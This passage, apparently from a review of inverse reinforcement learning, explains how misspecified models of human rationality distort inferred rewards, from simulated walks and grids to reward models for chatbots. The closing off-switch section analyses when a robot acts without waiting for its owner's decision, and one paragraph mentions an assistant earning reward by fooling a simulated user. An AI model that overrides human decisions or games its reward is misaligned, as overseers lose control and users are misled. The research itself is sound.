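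A sophisticated woman with the same rewards would know that she couldn't walk past the second shop. If a detour took her to the café in nine steps, it would be worth 9/10 = 0.9 to her. That is still more than the nearer doughnuts, so she would take it. An observer who knew nothing about temptation might think she enjoyed long walks. He might also suspect that she had been heading for a noodle shop on that route and didn't know it was closed. The model can represent that explanation too.

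Evans and colleagues then gave the model three outings by the same person, who chose doughnuts twice and took the detour to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. To see how this can happen, suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she is a café-lover who is easily tempted, and a 90 per cent chance that she simply prefers doughnuts. An easily tempted café-lover makes each of the three choices with probability 0.8. A doughnut-lover chooses doughnuts with probability 0.9 and takes the long detour with probability 0.05. Multiplying each initial probability by the probabilities of the three choices gives 0.1 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.051 for the café-lover and 0.9 × 0.9² × 0.05 ≈ 0.036 for the doughnut-lover, which makes the café-lover 58 per cent likely. The single detour outweighs the two doughnut choices because a doughnut-lover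 would hardly ever take it.

The conclusion depends on how much noise the observer considers plausible. If a doughnut-lover took the detour only once in a hundred outings, the person would be about 88 per cent likely to be a café-lover. Evans and colleagues report the same pattern in their model, where the probability rises above 0.59 as the prior probability of high noise falls.

To check the model, they asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier outings that suggested a liking for the café, and gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people who had seen no earlier outings wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds matched the model's top three, although people gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than temptation. Finally, 50 people judged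 the three outings, and 54 per cent of them thought the woman preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result doesn't rule out an even split.

The participants in these experiments judged the behaviour of a simulated woman. The results therefore suggest that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

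This model separates bias from goal using a list of possible biases, their mathematical form and the initial probabilities, so the list has to include the right bias. An owner may press stop out of habit without having false beliefs or discounting the future steeply. The model could then explain her presses only by noise, a false belief she doesn't hold, or a wish to keep everything.

### Learning the whole planner

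Shah and colleagues tested a more ambitious approach, in which a neural network called a value iteration network learns the planner without a list of biases. Value iteration is a standard way to find the best policy in a known environment. It gives every square on a map a value and repeatedly updates each value from those of the neighbouring squares. The network does ten rounds of a similar calculation, but learns the details of each update from examples. It takes a map and a reward for every square, and outputs the probability of each move.

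If the researchers know a person's reward, they can adjust the network's internal settings until it reproduces her moves. Once it has learned how she plans, they can keep those settings fixed and adjust the reward until the network reproduces her moves on a new map. They can also adjust both together.

All of this depends on a person planning the same way in similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It also doesn't rule out the negated pair, so they need one of two further assumptions, and they wrote an algorithm for each.

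The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks. It learns her planner from those tasks and uses it to infer her reward in the others. Suppose a robot knows that ten boxes are rubbish, but its owner presses stop over nine of them. Suppose also that she presses stop 99 per cent of the time for a box she wants to keep. If she then presses stop over her old papers, the robot's confidence that she wants them should rise only from 50 to 52 per cent. This correction is sensible if she presses stop as readily over papers she doesn't want as she does over rubbish, but if she is more careful with her papers, the robot will wrongly dismiss a press that she meant.

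The second algorithm needs no known rewards but assumes that people are close to optimal. It first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal agent on random maps. It then uses this network as the planner to infer a first guess at the person's rewards, and finally adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour. The final stage doesn't force the planner to stay near optimal, so the algorithm relies on its starting point to avoid explanations such as the negated pair.

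The tests used simulated people, whom Shah and colleagues call demonstrators, on random 14 × 14 grids. Seven squares on each grid had rewards or penalties, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. The six kinds of demonstrator were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. The overconfident ones underestimated the chance of slipping, and the underconfident ones overestimated it. Each kind came in versions with and without Boltzmann noise.

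Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, each a full policy for one grid. The first algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 of them with known rewards and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The second had to infer the rewards for all 8,000, but also trained on 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent. Shah and colleagues then computed the best plan for each inferred reward and measured how much of the highest possible true reward it collected.

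The table gives the results as percentages. The first two columns are averages over the six demonstrators in each group.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Learn both together, from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
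| Learn both together, without that start | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |

Both learning algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption. But the breakdown suggests that the second algorithm learned less about biases than its average of 86.4 per cent implies. It did no better than assuming optimality for demonstrators without noise, and only slightly better than assuming Boltzmann noise for those with noise. Its average was higher because each fixed assumption failed badly on one of the two groups. For the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated demonstrators, it scored 76 and 77 per cent, about the same as the Boltzmann assumption. The first algorithm scored almost 99 per cent on both, which is the clearest sign in these results that a network can learn a systematic bias and correct for it.

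The task also made some errors harmless. A demonstrator without noise usually reached the best square eventually, even after a detour. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is why assuming optimality worked well in those cases. An algorithm that identifies the best square can send someone there and collect nearly all the reward, even if it infers the wrong reward for every other square.

Without the near-optimal start, the second algorithm's average fell to 2.6 per cent for every one of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred reward hardly depended on whose behaviour the algorithm had observed. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards in place, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with about 63 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start. The planner seems to have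 reproduced the moves while depending little on the reward, much like the indifferent planner in the impossibility proof.

A method can also infer rewards well but predict moves poorly. Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation suited to an optimal demonstrator. Plans based on the rewards it inferred for that demonstrator collected 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, but it predicted only 25.7 per cent of the demonstrator's moves. This may be partly because several moves are often equally good, which makes the exact move hard to predict. A designer who chose between the methods by how well they predicted people's moves would pick the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

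For the same optimal demonstrator, the first algorithm reached 86.9 per cent, about 11 points less than the exact calculation, because the network's planning was approximate. The second algorithm's figure is uncertain because the paper labels its versions inconsistently. The text describes it as adjusting planner and reward together and reports 86.2 per cent, but the table gives that figure for adjusting them in turn and lists 88.5 per cent for adjusting them together.

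Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their results for demonstrators without noise fit this conclusion, since the exact calculation averaged 96 per cent and both learning algorithms about 87. But with noise, the exact calculation averaged only 48 per cent, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9, well below either learning algorithm. An exact method is therefore better only if its assumptions about the person are nearly right. They recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases. They tested no real people, partly because a simulation lets researchers check the inferred reward against the true one.

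### When the goal is already known

The tennis analysis mentioned earlier used real data on people whose goal is fairly clear. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024; in print 2025), Anderson, Rosen and colleagues studied how top players choose where to serve. They set the reward at 1 for winning the current service game and 0 for losing it. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. She needs to know how likely each serve is to land in, and how likely she is to win the rally if it does.

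Anderson and colleagues first estimated these probabilities from the results of real points, then estimated them again with the extra requirement that the server's choices make sense given the probabilities. They interpret the second set as the server's beliefs, and any difference between the two sets as a mistake in those beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that the method also needs restrictions on the form beliefs can take. Without them, the researchers could fit a separate belief for every score and every recent serve, which would give them far too much freedom.

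Servers appear to lose many games through these mistakes. According to the estimates, Rafael Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Novak Djokovic but could have won 91.5 per cent by choosing the best direction each time. Under tennis scoring, a small improvement on each point produces a larger one in games won. A server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 per cent of service games instead of half. Anderson and colleagues don't advise players to adopt the calculated strategy, because an opponent would eventually notice the pattern and adapt.

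They also tried to find out whether players plan badly or hold false beliefs. They compared models of a server who plans for the whole service game, only the current point, or only the current serve. Of the ten pairs of players they examined most closely, the whole-game model fitted best for one, the current-point model for four and the current-serve model for three. For the other two, a purely statistical model fitted better than all three.

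However, a player with correct beliefs would lose very little by looking only as far as the end of the point. Nadal would still win about 92 per cent of his service games against Djokovic. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute most of the loss to false beliefs.

This is much stronger human evidence than simulated walks or grids, since the players were experts with a lot at stake. But the study assumes what the players want rather than inferring it, and it also assumes that they choose well given their beliefs. The estimates leave little room for random error, so beliefs have to explain nearly everything that the assumed goals don't. A player who varied his serves from habit could appear to hold whatever beliefs would justify the habit. If he also wanted to save energy or hide his best serve until a later set, that would show up as a false belief too.

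### Limits on how far people think ahead

People also make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to it when the route is easy to find. When the orange star is equally far away but the route is harder to work out, she goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann model can't explain the change, because its predictions depend only on how good each option is, not on how hard that is to work out.

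In a household, an owner might save a box of her papers when the robot shows her the top page, but let the robot throw the box out when she would have to search through it. She wants the same thing both times. A robot that understood this would show her the important page before asking whether to throw the box out, much as Jacob and colleagues suggest giving the person in the maze a hint.

They assume that a person runs a particular search procedure and stops after a certain number of steps, which they call her inference budget. A tree search, for example, explores more future moves the longer it runs. The budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the model learns how often each person uses each budget and averages over them:

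P(a | s) = Σ P(budget) P(a | s, R, budget).

Running a new search for every budget would be slow. Jacob and colleagues use procedures that have a usable answer at every step, so one long search supplies the answers for all the shorter ones.

Jacob and colleagues inferred rewards and budgets together only for simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the model recovered these budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44 per cent of their moves in new positions, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. The researchers attribute its remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards. Even under these ideal conditions, in which the agents followed exactly the procedure the model assumed, it inferred budgets more accurately than rewards.

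The other two tests used records of real people whose goals were known. In one, a speaker described a colour so that a partner could pick it out from three. The budget was the number of times the speaker reasoned about how the partner would interpret the words. In the other, people played chess. Stronger players and players with more time appeared to search further, as one would expect if the budgets measure how much people think.

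The gains in prediction were small. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 for the best rival that adjusted for players' strength. In the colour game, it did slightly better than a Boltzmann model when the researchers grouped people by skill, and slightly worse when they grouped the rounds by difficulty. The model separates bias from goal by assuming that people use a particular search procedure. The human tests don't show whether it would recover a goal that the researchers didn't already know.

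The choice of problems can also make a person's preferences easier to identify. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions made without knowing all the facts, where a person's preferences are how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. It finds that these preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that uncertain decisions can identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

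An owner's uncertainty can help the robot learn what she values. If she always knows what is in a box, her choices don't show how she weighs a lost document against unnecessary clutter. But suppose she keeps boxes with a 10 per cent chance of containing something important and discards those with a 5 per cent chance. If she decides well, losing the document must be between 9 and 19 times as bad for her as keeping a useless box. In this simple example, as in the tax office one, the robot still has to know what she believes.

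### Learned models of people in AI assistants

An assistant that works alongside someone needs to predict how she will act and respond. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The person can see a blueprint of the house but the assistant can't, so it has to infer the goal from what she builds and removes. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while most earlier studies of this kind considered about ten or fewer.

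To learn how people build, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. The researchers had chosen the houses, so they knew the goal in every session, as in Shah and colleagues' first algorithm. They compared three kinds of human model. The first pursued the goal almost optimally, and one of its two versions approximated Boltzmann rationality. The second imitated the recorded players. The third searched for good moves but favoured those to which the imitation model assigned higher probability.

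The models that pursued the goal almost optimally described real people badly. After ten minutes, players working alone had finished 80 per cent of a house on average, while the near-Boltzmann model had finished 99 per cent. It was also by far the worst at predicting individual actions. The best imitation model predicted actions most accurately but had finished only 41 per cent, probably because its small mistakes accumulated. The combined model predicted actions nearly as well and had finished 75 per cent, close to the human average.

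Laidlaw and colleagues trained their main assistant with the combined model. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. They also tested it with real people, each of whom built the same house four times: alone, with this assistant, with a conventionally trained one, and with a human expert. People needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the conventional assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

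The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Similarly, when the robot's owner presses stop, she would want the robot to work out what she objected to and apply that elsewhere. But a player with a blueprint has a clear goal and can easily see a mistake, so her corrections are unusually reliable.

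The players' goals were known in the recorded sessions, so their biases could be separated from their goals. With new players, the assistant also relies on them wanting houses similar to those in its training data and building in roughly the same way as the people it learned from. The study shows that an assistant with a learned human model can help real people, but not how much of the benefit came from that model, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared assistants trained with different human models only in simulation.

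They propose a similar method for training chatbots. One language model would receive a description of a task and play a user asking for help with it, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. The assistant would see only this user's messages. Another language model, also given the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so the assistant wouldn't earn a reward by fooling the simulated user.

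The designer would again know the goal because the designer supplied it. The method would also assume that simulated users make mistakes and omissions like those of real people. If simulated users explained themselves more clearly than real ones do, the assistant could learn to treat anything a person left out as something she didn't want. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the method as future work and report no test of it.

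## How a wrong model of rationality distorts the inferred reward

The methods for learning biases produce approximate models of people at best. When a robot's model leaves out the real reason for a person's choice, the robot has to explain the choice some other way, often by changing its estimate of the reward. A small error in the model sometimes causes a similarly small error in the inferred reward, but in other cases even a tiny error can reverse what the robot thinks its owner wants.

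### Growing surer of the wrong reward

Many IRL methods pick the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. With unlimited data, this is the reward whose predicted choice frequencies come closest to the person's real ones. If the model of rationality excludes the way the person decides, that reward may be far from the true one. More data then only increases confidence in the wrong reward, as with the owner who presses stop out of habit.

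Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. She does the work on the ninth day. An observer who assumes that she chooses optimally, apart from an unknown amount of random noise, is very confident after six days that R is less than 1, meaning the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she finishes it after all, the observer's estimate of R jumps back almost to where it started. An observer who also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

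A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the estimate jumps. Suppose the observer who allows only for noise starts with four equally likely possibilities: Alice cares about the paper or doesn't, and she is careful or erratic. If she is careful and cares, she works each day with probability 0.9, because waiting gains her nothing. If she is careful and doesn't care, that probability is 0.0001. If she is erratic, it is 0.5 whether or not she cares. After six days of waiting, the observer is 98 per cent sure that she doesn't care. After she works on the ninth day, he is only 51 per cent sure that she doesn't care, but 98 per cent sure that she is erratic. Both confident conclusions were wrong, since she cared about the paper and put it off for a systematic reason.

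False assumptions about what a person knows or can do have similar effects. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting her passwords, and an algorithm that infers she likes resetting them. Errors can also enter before the inference begins, when software turns a video into a list of actions. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex and the software records this as a choice, the inference starts from the assumption that the action expresses his values.

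Checking the model's predictions may not expose the mistake, as in Shah and colleagues' tests. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal but gets two days wrong for other reasons predicts only 98, even though it describes what she wants much more accurately.

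### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct reward. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure its error as the squared distance between the true and the inferred parameters. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

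D = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)],

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and q(a) is the probability the model gives it. D is zero when the two agree everywhere.

Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, for any set of observations and any assumed model, there can be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She gains more from low numbers if θ is near 0 and from high numbers if θ is near 1. Her θ is near 0, but she greatly overestimates the value of numbers in a tiny interval around 1. An observer who sees her pick 1 concludes that θ is near 1.

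Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to be exactly where the observations fall. If the interval is small enough to keep her behaviour close to the model, she will hardly ever pick a number from it.

The paper's second theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as θ changes. The average squared error in the reward is then at most 2D/c, with D averaged over the situations the person encounters.

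With unlimited data, no reward can make the model predict her choices better than her own choice probabilities do, and under the true reward the model does worse than those probabilities by D. The inferred reward, which fits best, can therefore fit better than the true one by at most D. Log-concavity means the fit worsens by at least (c/2)d² at a distance d from the inferred reward. If the true reward is at distance d, then (c/2)d² ≤ D.

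Let θ be how much better stopping the robot is for the owner than letting it carry on, and let β be 1. Suppose her habit of pressing stop works like a bonus of 0.5 for pressing it. If she is indifferent, she presses stop 62 per cent of the time, while a model without the habit predicts 50 per cent. D is only 0.03, but the robot infers that stopping is better by 0.5. If it considers only values of θ between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 and the theorem limits the error to 0.56, close to the actual error of 0.5. If it considers values between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 3. When preferences are strong, choices hardly change with the reward, so a model that predicts choices almost correctly can still get the reward badly wrong.

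Log-concavity seems natural for many choices. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

For a short-sighted person, they prove that D is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

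where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. The limit shrinks to zero as the assumed factor approaches the true one, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, it is 300. For comparison, a model that expects a person to press stop 1 per cent of the time, when she really does so 99 per cent of the time, has a divergence of only 4.5.

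The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. Simulated people crossed small grids towards a goal worth 3, past lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. As their behaviour moved away from the noisily optimal model, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew steadily, without sudden jumps.

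Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then built human models by mixing the network's behaviour with that of a near-optimal player in varying proportions. The observer located the pad more accurately when the model contained more of the human behaviour.

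This is a favourable test because the reward was a single number and each better model contained a larger share of an exact copy of the behaviour it had to explain. Researchers improving a model of real people usually correct one bias at a time, which could make the inferred reward less accurate if the remaining biases had been cancelling out the corrected one.

### Which mistakes an inference method tolerates

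Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the parameters greatly but not the ranking of plans. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for keeping the papers are very close but lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate also object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true.

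Their own approach begins with an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), in which f is the observer's model of how a reward leads to a policy and g is the way the person really decides. If her true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). For f to be robust to g, every such R′ must be equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f would yield a reward equivalent to the true one if f were correct, and that g never produces a policy that f rules out.

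Two rewards can be called equivalent if the same policies are best under both. A stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table lists the departures from each model that still let the observer infer an equivalent reward. The maximum-entropy model, which Cao and colleagues studied, is related to the Boltzmann model.

| Observer's model | Finds the right best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
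|---|---|---|
| Optimal person | no departure is safe | not even a correct model ensures this |
| Boltzmann noise | she sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | only the noise level is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | her policy is one the model would predict for some reward with the same best policies | only the noise level is wrong |

The Boltzmann model tolerates the most error because it treats the most frequent action as the best one. If the owner chooses the best of three plans 40 per cent of the time and the others 35 and 25 per cent, the observer may misjudge how much better the best plan is, but will still identify it. If a habit or bias makes an inferior action the most frequent, the observer will mistake that action for the best. Both noisy models tolerate any amount of error in the noise level, and Skalse and Abate note elsewhere that the size of this error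 may even depend on the reward.

None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of each action's outcomes. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that with a slight error of this kind, the inferred reward would still be similar to the true one. In 2024 they measured similarity with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. They proved that no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however slight the error.

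Suppose the robot believes that the study door opens on half of all attempts, when it really opens on 51 per cent, and that one candidate reward gives 1,000 whenever the door opens and −1,000 whenever it sticks. The robot calculates that these amounts cancel on average, so it concludes that adding them to the owner's reward wouldn't change her behaviour, and it can't rule them out by watching her. In reality they add an average of 20 points to the value of each attempt, or subtract 20 if the signs are reversed. Potential-based shaping causes a similar error when the discount factor is slightly wrong, because its terms cancel only at the factor used to construct them.

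Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, meaning one in which small changes to the reward make small changes to the policy, is safe against small changes in the observed behaviour. With β = 1, an owner presses stop 50.25 per cent of the time if stopping is 0.01 better for her, and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is 0.01 worse. A bias of half a percentage point in the observed behaviour can make the robot confuse the two cases. The mistake would do little harm in either case, but limiting the robot to large rewards doesn't make a continuous model safe, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping that has no effect on the owner's choices.

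These results seem to contradict the limits that Hong and colleagues proved because the two papers consider different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues describe the reward with a few parameters that the data can determine, which excludes rewards such as a thousand points at the study door. Skalse and Abate allow any reward and analyze the worst case. They acknowledge that a narrower set of rewards might remove the counterexamples, provided it still contains the true reward.

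Many learning algorithms also favour small or simple rewards, which makes such extreme ones less likely. Some errors cancel out. If a Boltzmann observer infers the reward with the wrong discount factor and then plans with the same factor in the same house, it still ranks the owner's most frequent actions as the best. The error causes problems when the robot takes the reward to a new house or corrects its discount factor without learning the reward again.

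### What a correctly modelled bias reveals

A perfectly rational person's choices can reveal little about her reward. If she is better off keeping the papers than losing them, she presses stop every time, whether they are worth 1 or 4. With a noise level of 2, she presses it 62 per cent of the time if they are worth 1 and 88 per cent if they are worth 4, so an observer who knows the noise level can work out their value from how often she presses it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some choices a rational person's policy reveals nothing about which of arbitrarily many rewards she has, while a noisily rational person's policy identifies it exactly.

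Systematic biases can also make behaviour more informative about the reward. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead made much the same manoeuvre under all four, but one who planned only three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned typically gave the true reward a probability of 50 per cent for three steps, 44 per cent for five and 25 per cent for seven, which is no better than guessing among the four.

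Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They tested eight departures from rationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, each at several strengths. With 30 observed steps, all but one, a bias based on loss aversion, were more informative than perfect rationality at their best strength. At other strengths, especially extreme ones, many biases made inference harder.

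These gains depend on the observer having the right model. When the person had a systematic bias and the observer assumed Boltzmann noise, the observer's inference could be worse than no inference. For example, an observer who starts by giving each of four possible rewards a 25 per cent chance is worse off if he ends up giving the true one 1 per cent. In one grid, a person who looked at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because a larger one was more than four steps away. The Boltzmann observer took this as evidence that the distant reward wasn't much better.

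An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of this harm. Knowing that the person was short-sighted, for example, usually gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann noise, even if the observer misjudged how short-sighted she was or used the wrong formula for it. This fits the explanation for the disagreement over discount factors, since an observer who chooses among 64 modest rewards can't be misled by an enormous one. These experiments used only simulated people, so they don't show whether researchers can identify the right type of bias in a real person.

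### One noise level for every kind of feedback

People can tell a machine what they want in several ways, and each is a choice from a set of options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes them this way, using a framework that Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020. Someone who compares two courses of action chooses one of them, someone who rates a course of action chooses a number, and someone who demonstrates a task chooses from everything she could have done. A machine can apply the Boltzmann formula to all these choices, but a person may make one kind much more carefully than another.

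Researchers often use the same noise level for every type of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends using data to estimate a separate level for each type. In simulations and a study with real people, overestimating human rationality could badly damage both the inferred reward and the decisions based on it. Fitting the noise level to human data improved the results even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model couldn't represent.

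The finding that a wrong noise level is harmless applies to a single source of unlimited data, where the noise level affects only the scale of the reward. When a robot combines several sources, each source's noise level determines how much weight it gets.

Suppose the owner presses stop on three occasions while distracted, with β = 2, but when the robot asks her at a quiet moment, with β = 0.5, she says she would rather have the box gone. Suppose too that the robot initially considers it equally likely that stopping is one point better or one point worse for her. Each choice shifts the log odds that stopping is better by 1/β, so the presses add 1.5 and her answer subtracts 2. The robot should be 62 per cent sure that she wants the box gone. If it uses β = 0.5 throughout, the presses add 6 while her answer still subtracts 2, and it becomes 98 per cent sure that she wants to keep the box.

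The noise level also affects which kind of feedback is most useful. The 2022 paper found that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even when both are equally noisy. A simple case suggests why. Suppose there are 100 ways to tidy a hallway, and one is worth 1 to the owner while the rest are worth 0. With β = 1, she demonstrates the valuable way less than 3 per cent of the time, because the 99 worthless ways are together far more probable. If the robot asks her to compare it with one other, she picks it 73 per cent of the time. With less noise, at β = 0.1, she demonstrates it more than 99 per cent of the time, so one demonstration singles out the right way among all 100, which would take many comparisons.

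### Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers of chatbots commonly have people compare two answers to the same question and train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict which one they prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the predictions is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a positive strength and sets the probability of preferring A to B at

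P(A over B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)).

If the strength of an answer is exp(r), where r is its reward, this becomes

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Training the network to maximize the probability of the recorded preferences is therefore IRL that models the evaluator as noisily rational, with the same noise level for every evaluator and question.

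Fixing β at 1 does no harm if the true noise level is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that evaluators find medical answers hard to judge and fluency easy. A correct medical answer is worth 4 points more than a wrong one, but their noise level is 4, so they pick the correct one 73 per cent of the time. A fluent answer is worth 1 point more than a clumsy one, and with a noise level of 0.5 they pick it 88 per cent of the time. The reward model assigns 1 point to correctness and 2 to fluency. It will score a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy correct one, although the correct one is 3 points better for the user.

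A bias that evaluators share enters the reward directly. If they in effect add 1 point to a longer answer, they will choose it 62 per cent of the time even when the shorter one is better by 0.5. The reward model then scores the longer answer 0.5 higher, just as the robot treats its owner's habit as a preference. The effect can grow during training, because a chatbot rewarded for length may produce longer answers than any the evaluators compared.

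The model also treats disagreement between people as noise. If 60 per cent of evaluators firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B, it infers a small advantage of 0.4 points for A, exactly as it would if every evaluator were nearly indifferent. Now suppose there are three equal groups of evaluators, and one ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two-thirds of evaluators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. More comparisons from the same groups would only increase the model's confidence in the false conclusion that evaluators are indifferent between the answers.

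Estimating a separate noise level for each evaluator and each kind of question would correct the medical example but not the bias towards length, which it could make worse. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so a method that judges reliability by consistency would assign her a very low noise level and weight her choices heavily. To detect the problem, the developer needs some answers whose quality is known from another source, much as Shah and colleagues' first algorithm needs tasks where the reward is already known.

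## How errors about human rationality change the incentive to obey

A wrong model of a person's rationality distorts the reward an AI infers from her past choices and changes how the AI treats her next order. We can isolate the second effect in the off-switch game by fixing what the robot believes about an action and changing only what it believes about the person. The numbers in this section's examples are invented for illustration.

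### Trusting her too little or too much

Suppose that throwing out the box is worth either 4 or −4 to the owner. The robot thinks it is good with probability p, which is at least one half, and expects her to decide correctly with probability q in either case. Acting at once is worth 4p − 4(1 − p) = 4(2p − 1). Waiting for her decision is worth 4pq − 4(1 − p)(1 − q) = 4(p + q − 1), so the deference incentive is

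Δ = 4(q − p).

The robot defers to the human only if it estimates that she is more likely to be right than it is. Wängberg and colleagues treat this as a conflict between two players because the robot and the human can disagree about what is good for her, even though the robot's only goal is to benefit her.

If she is noisily rational, q is 1/(1 + exp(−4/β)), and a robot with p = 0.6 defers as long as it believes β is below about 9.9. Suppose β is really 2, so she decides correctly 88 per cent of the time, but the robot believes it is 12, which would make her right only 58 per cent of the time. The robot acts without asking her, and she loses 1.12 on average. If β is really 12 and the robot believes it is 2, the robot asks her even though she is slightly less reliable than its own guess, and she loses only 0.07 on average.

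| Robot's confidence | True β | Believed β | What the robot does | Her average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 12 | Acts without asking | 1.12 |
| 60% | 12 | 2 | Waits | 0.07 |
| 95% | 1 | 12 | Acts without asking | 0.13 |
| 95% | 12 | 1 | Waits | 1.47 |

When the robot is 95 per cent confident in its action (p = 0.95), it can lose more by trusting a person too much than by trusting her too little. A robot that wrongly acts can lose at most 4(1 − p), the loss if she would always have been right. A robot that wrongly waits for a noisily rational person can lose at most 4(p − ½), because she is right at least half the time. The two limits are equal at p = 0.75, and below that, a designer who is unsure of β should worry more about underrating the person. A systematic bias can make her wrong more than half the time, which raises the possible loss from waiting.

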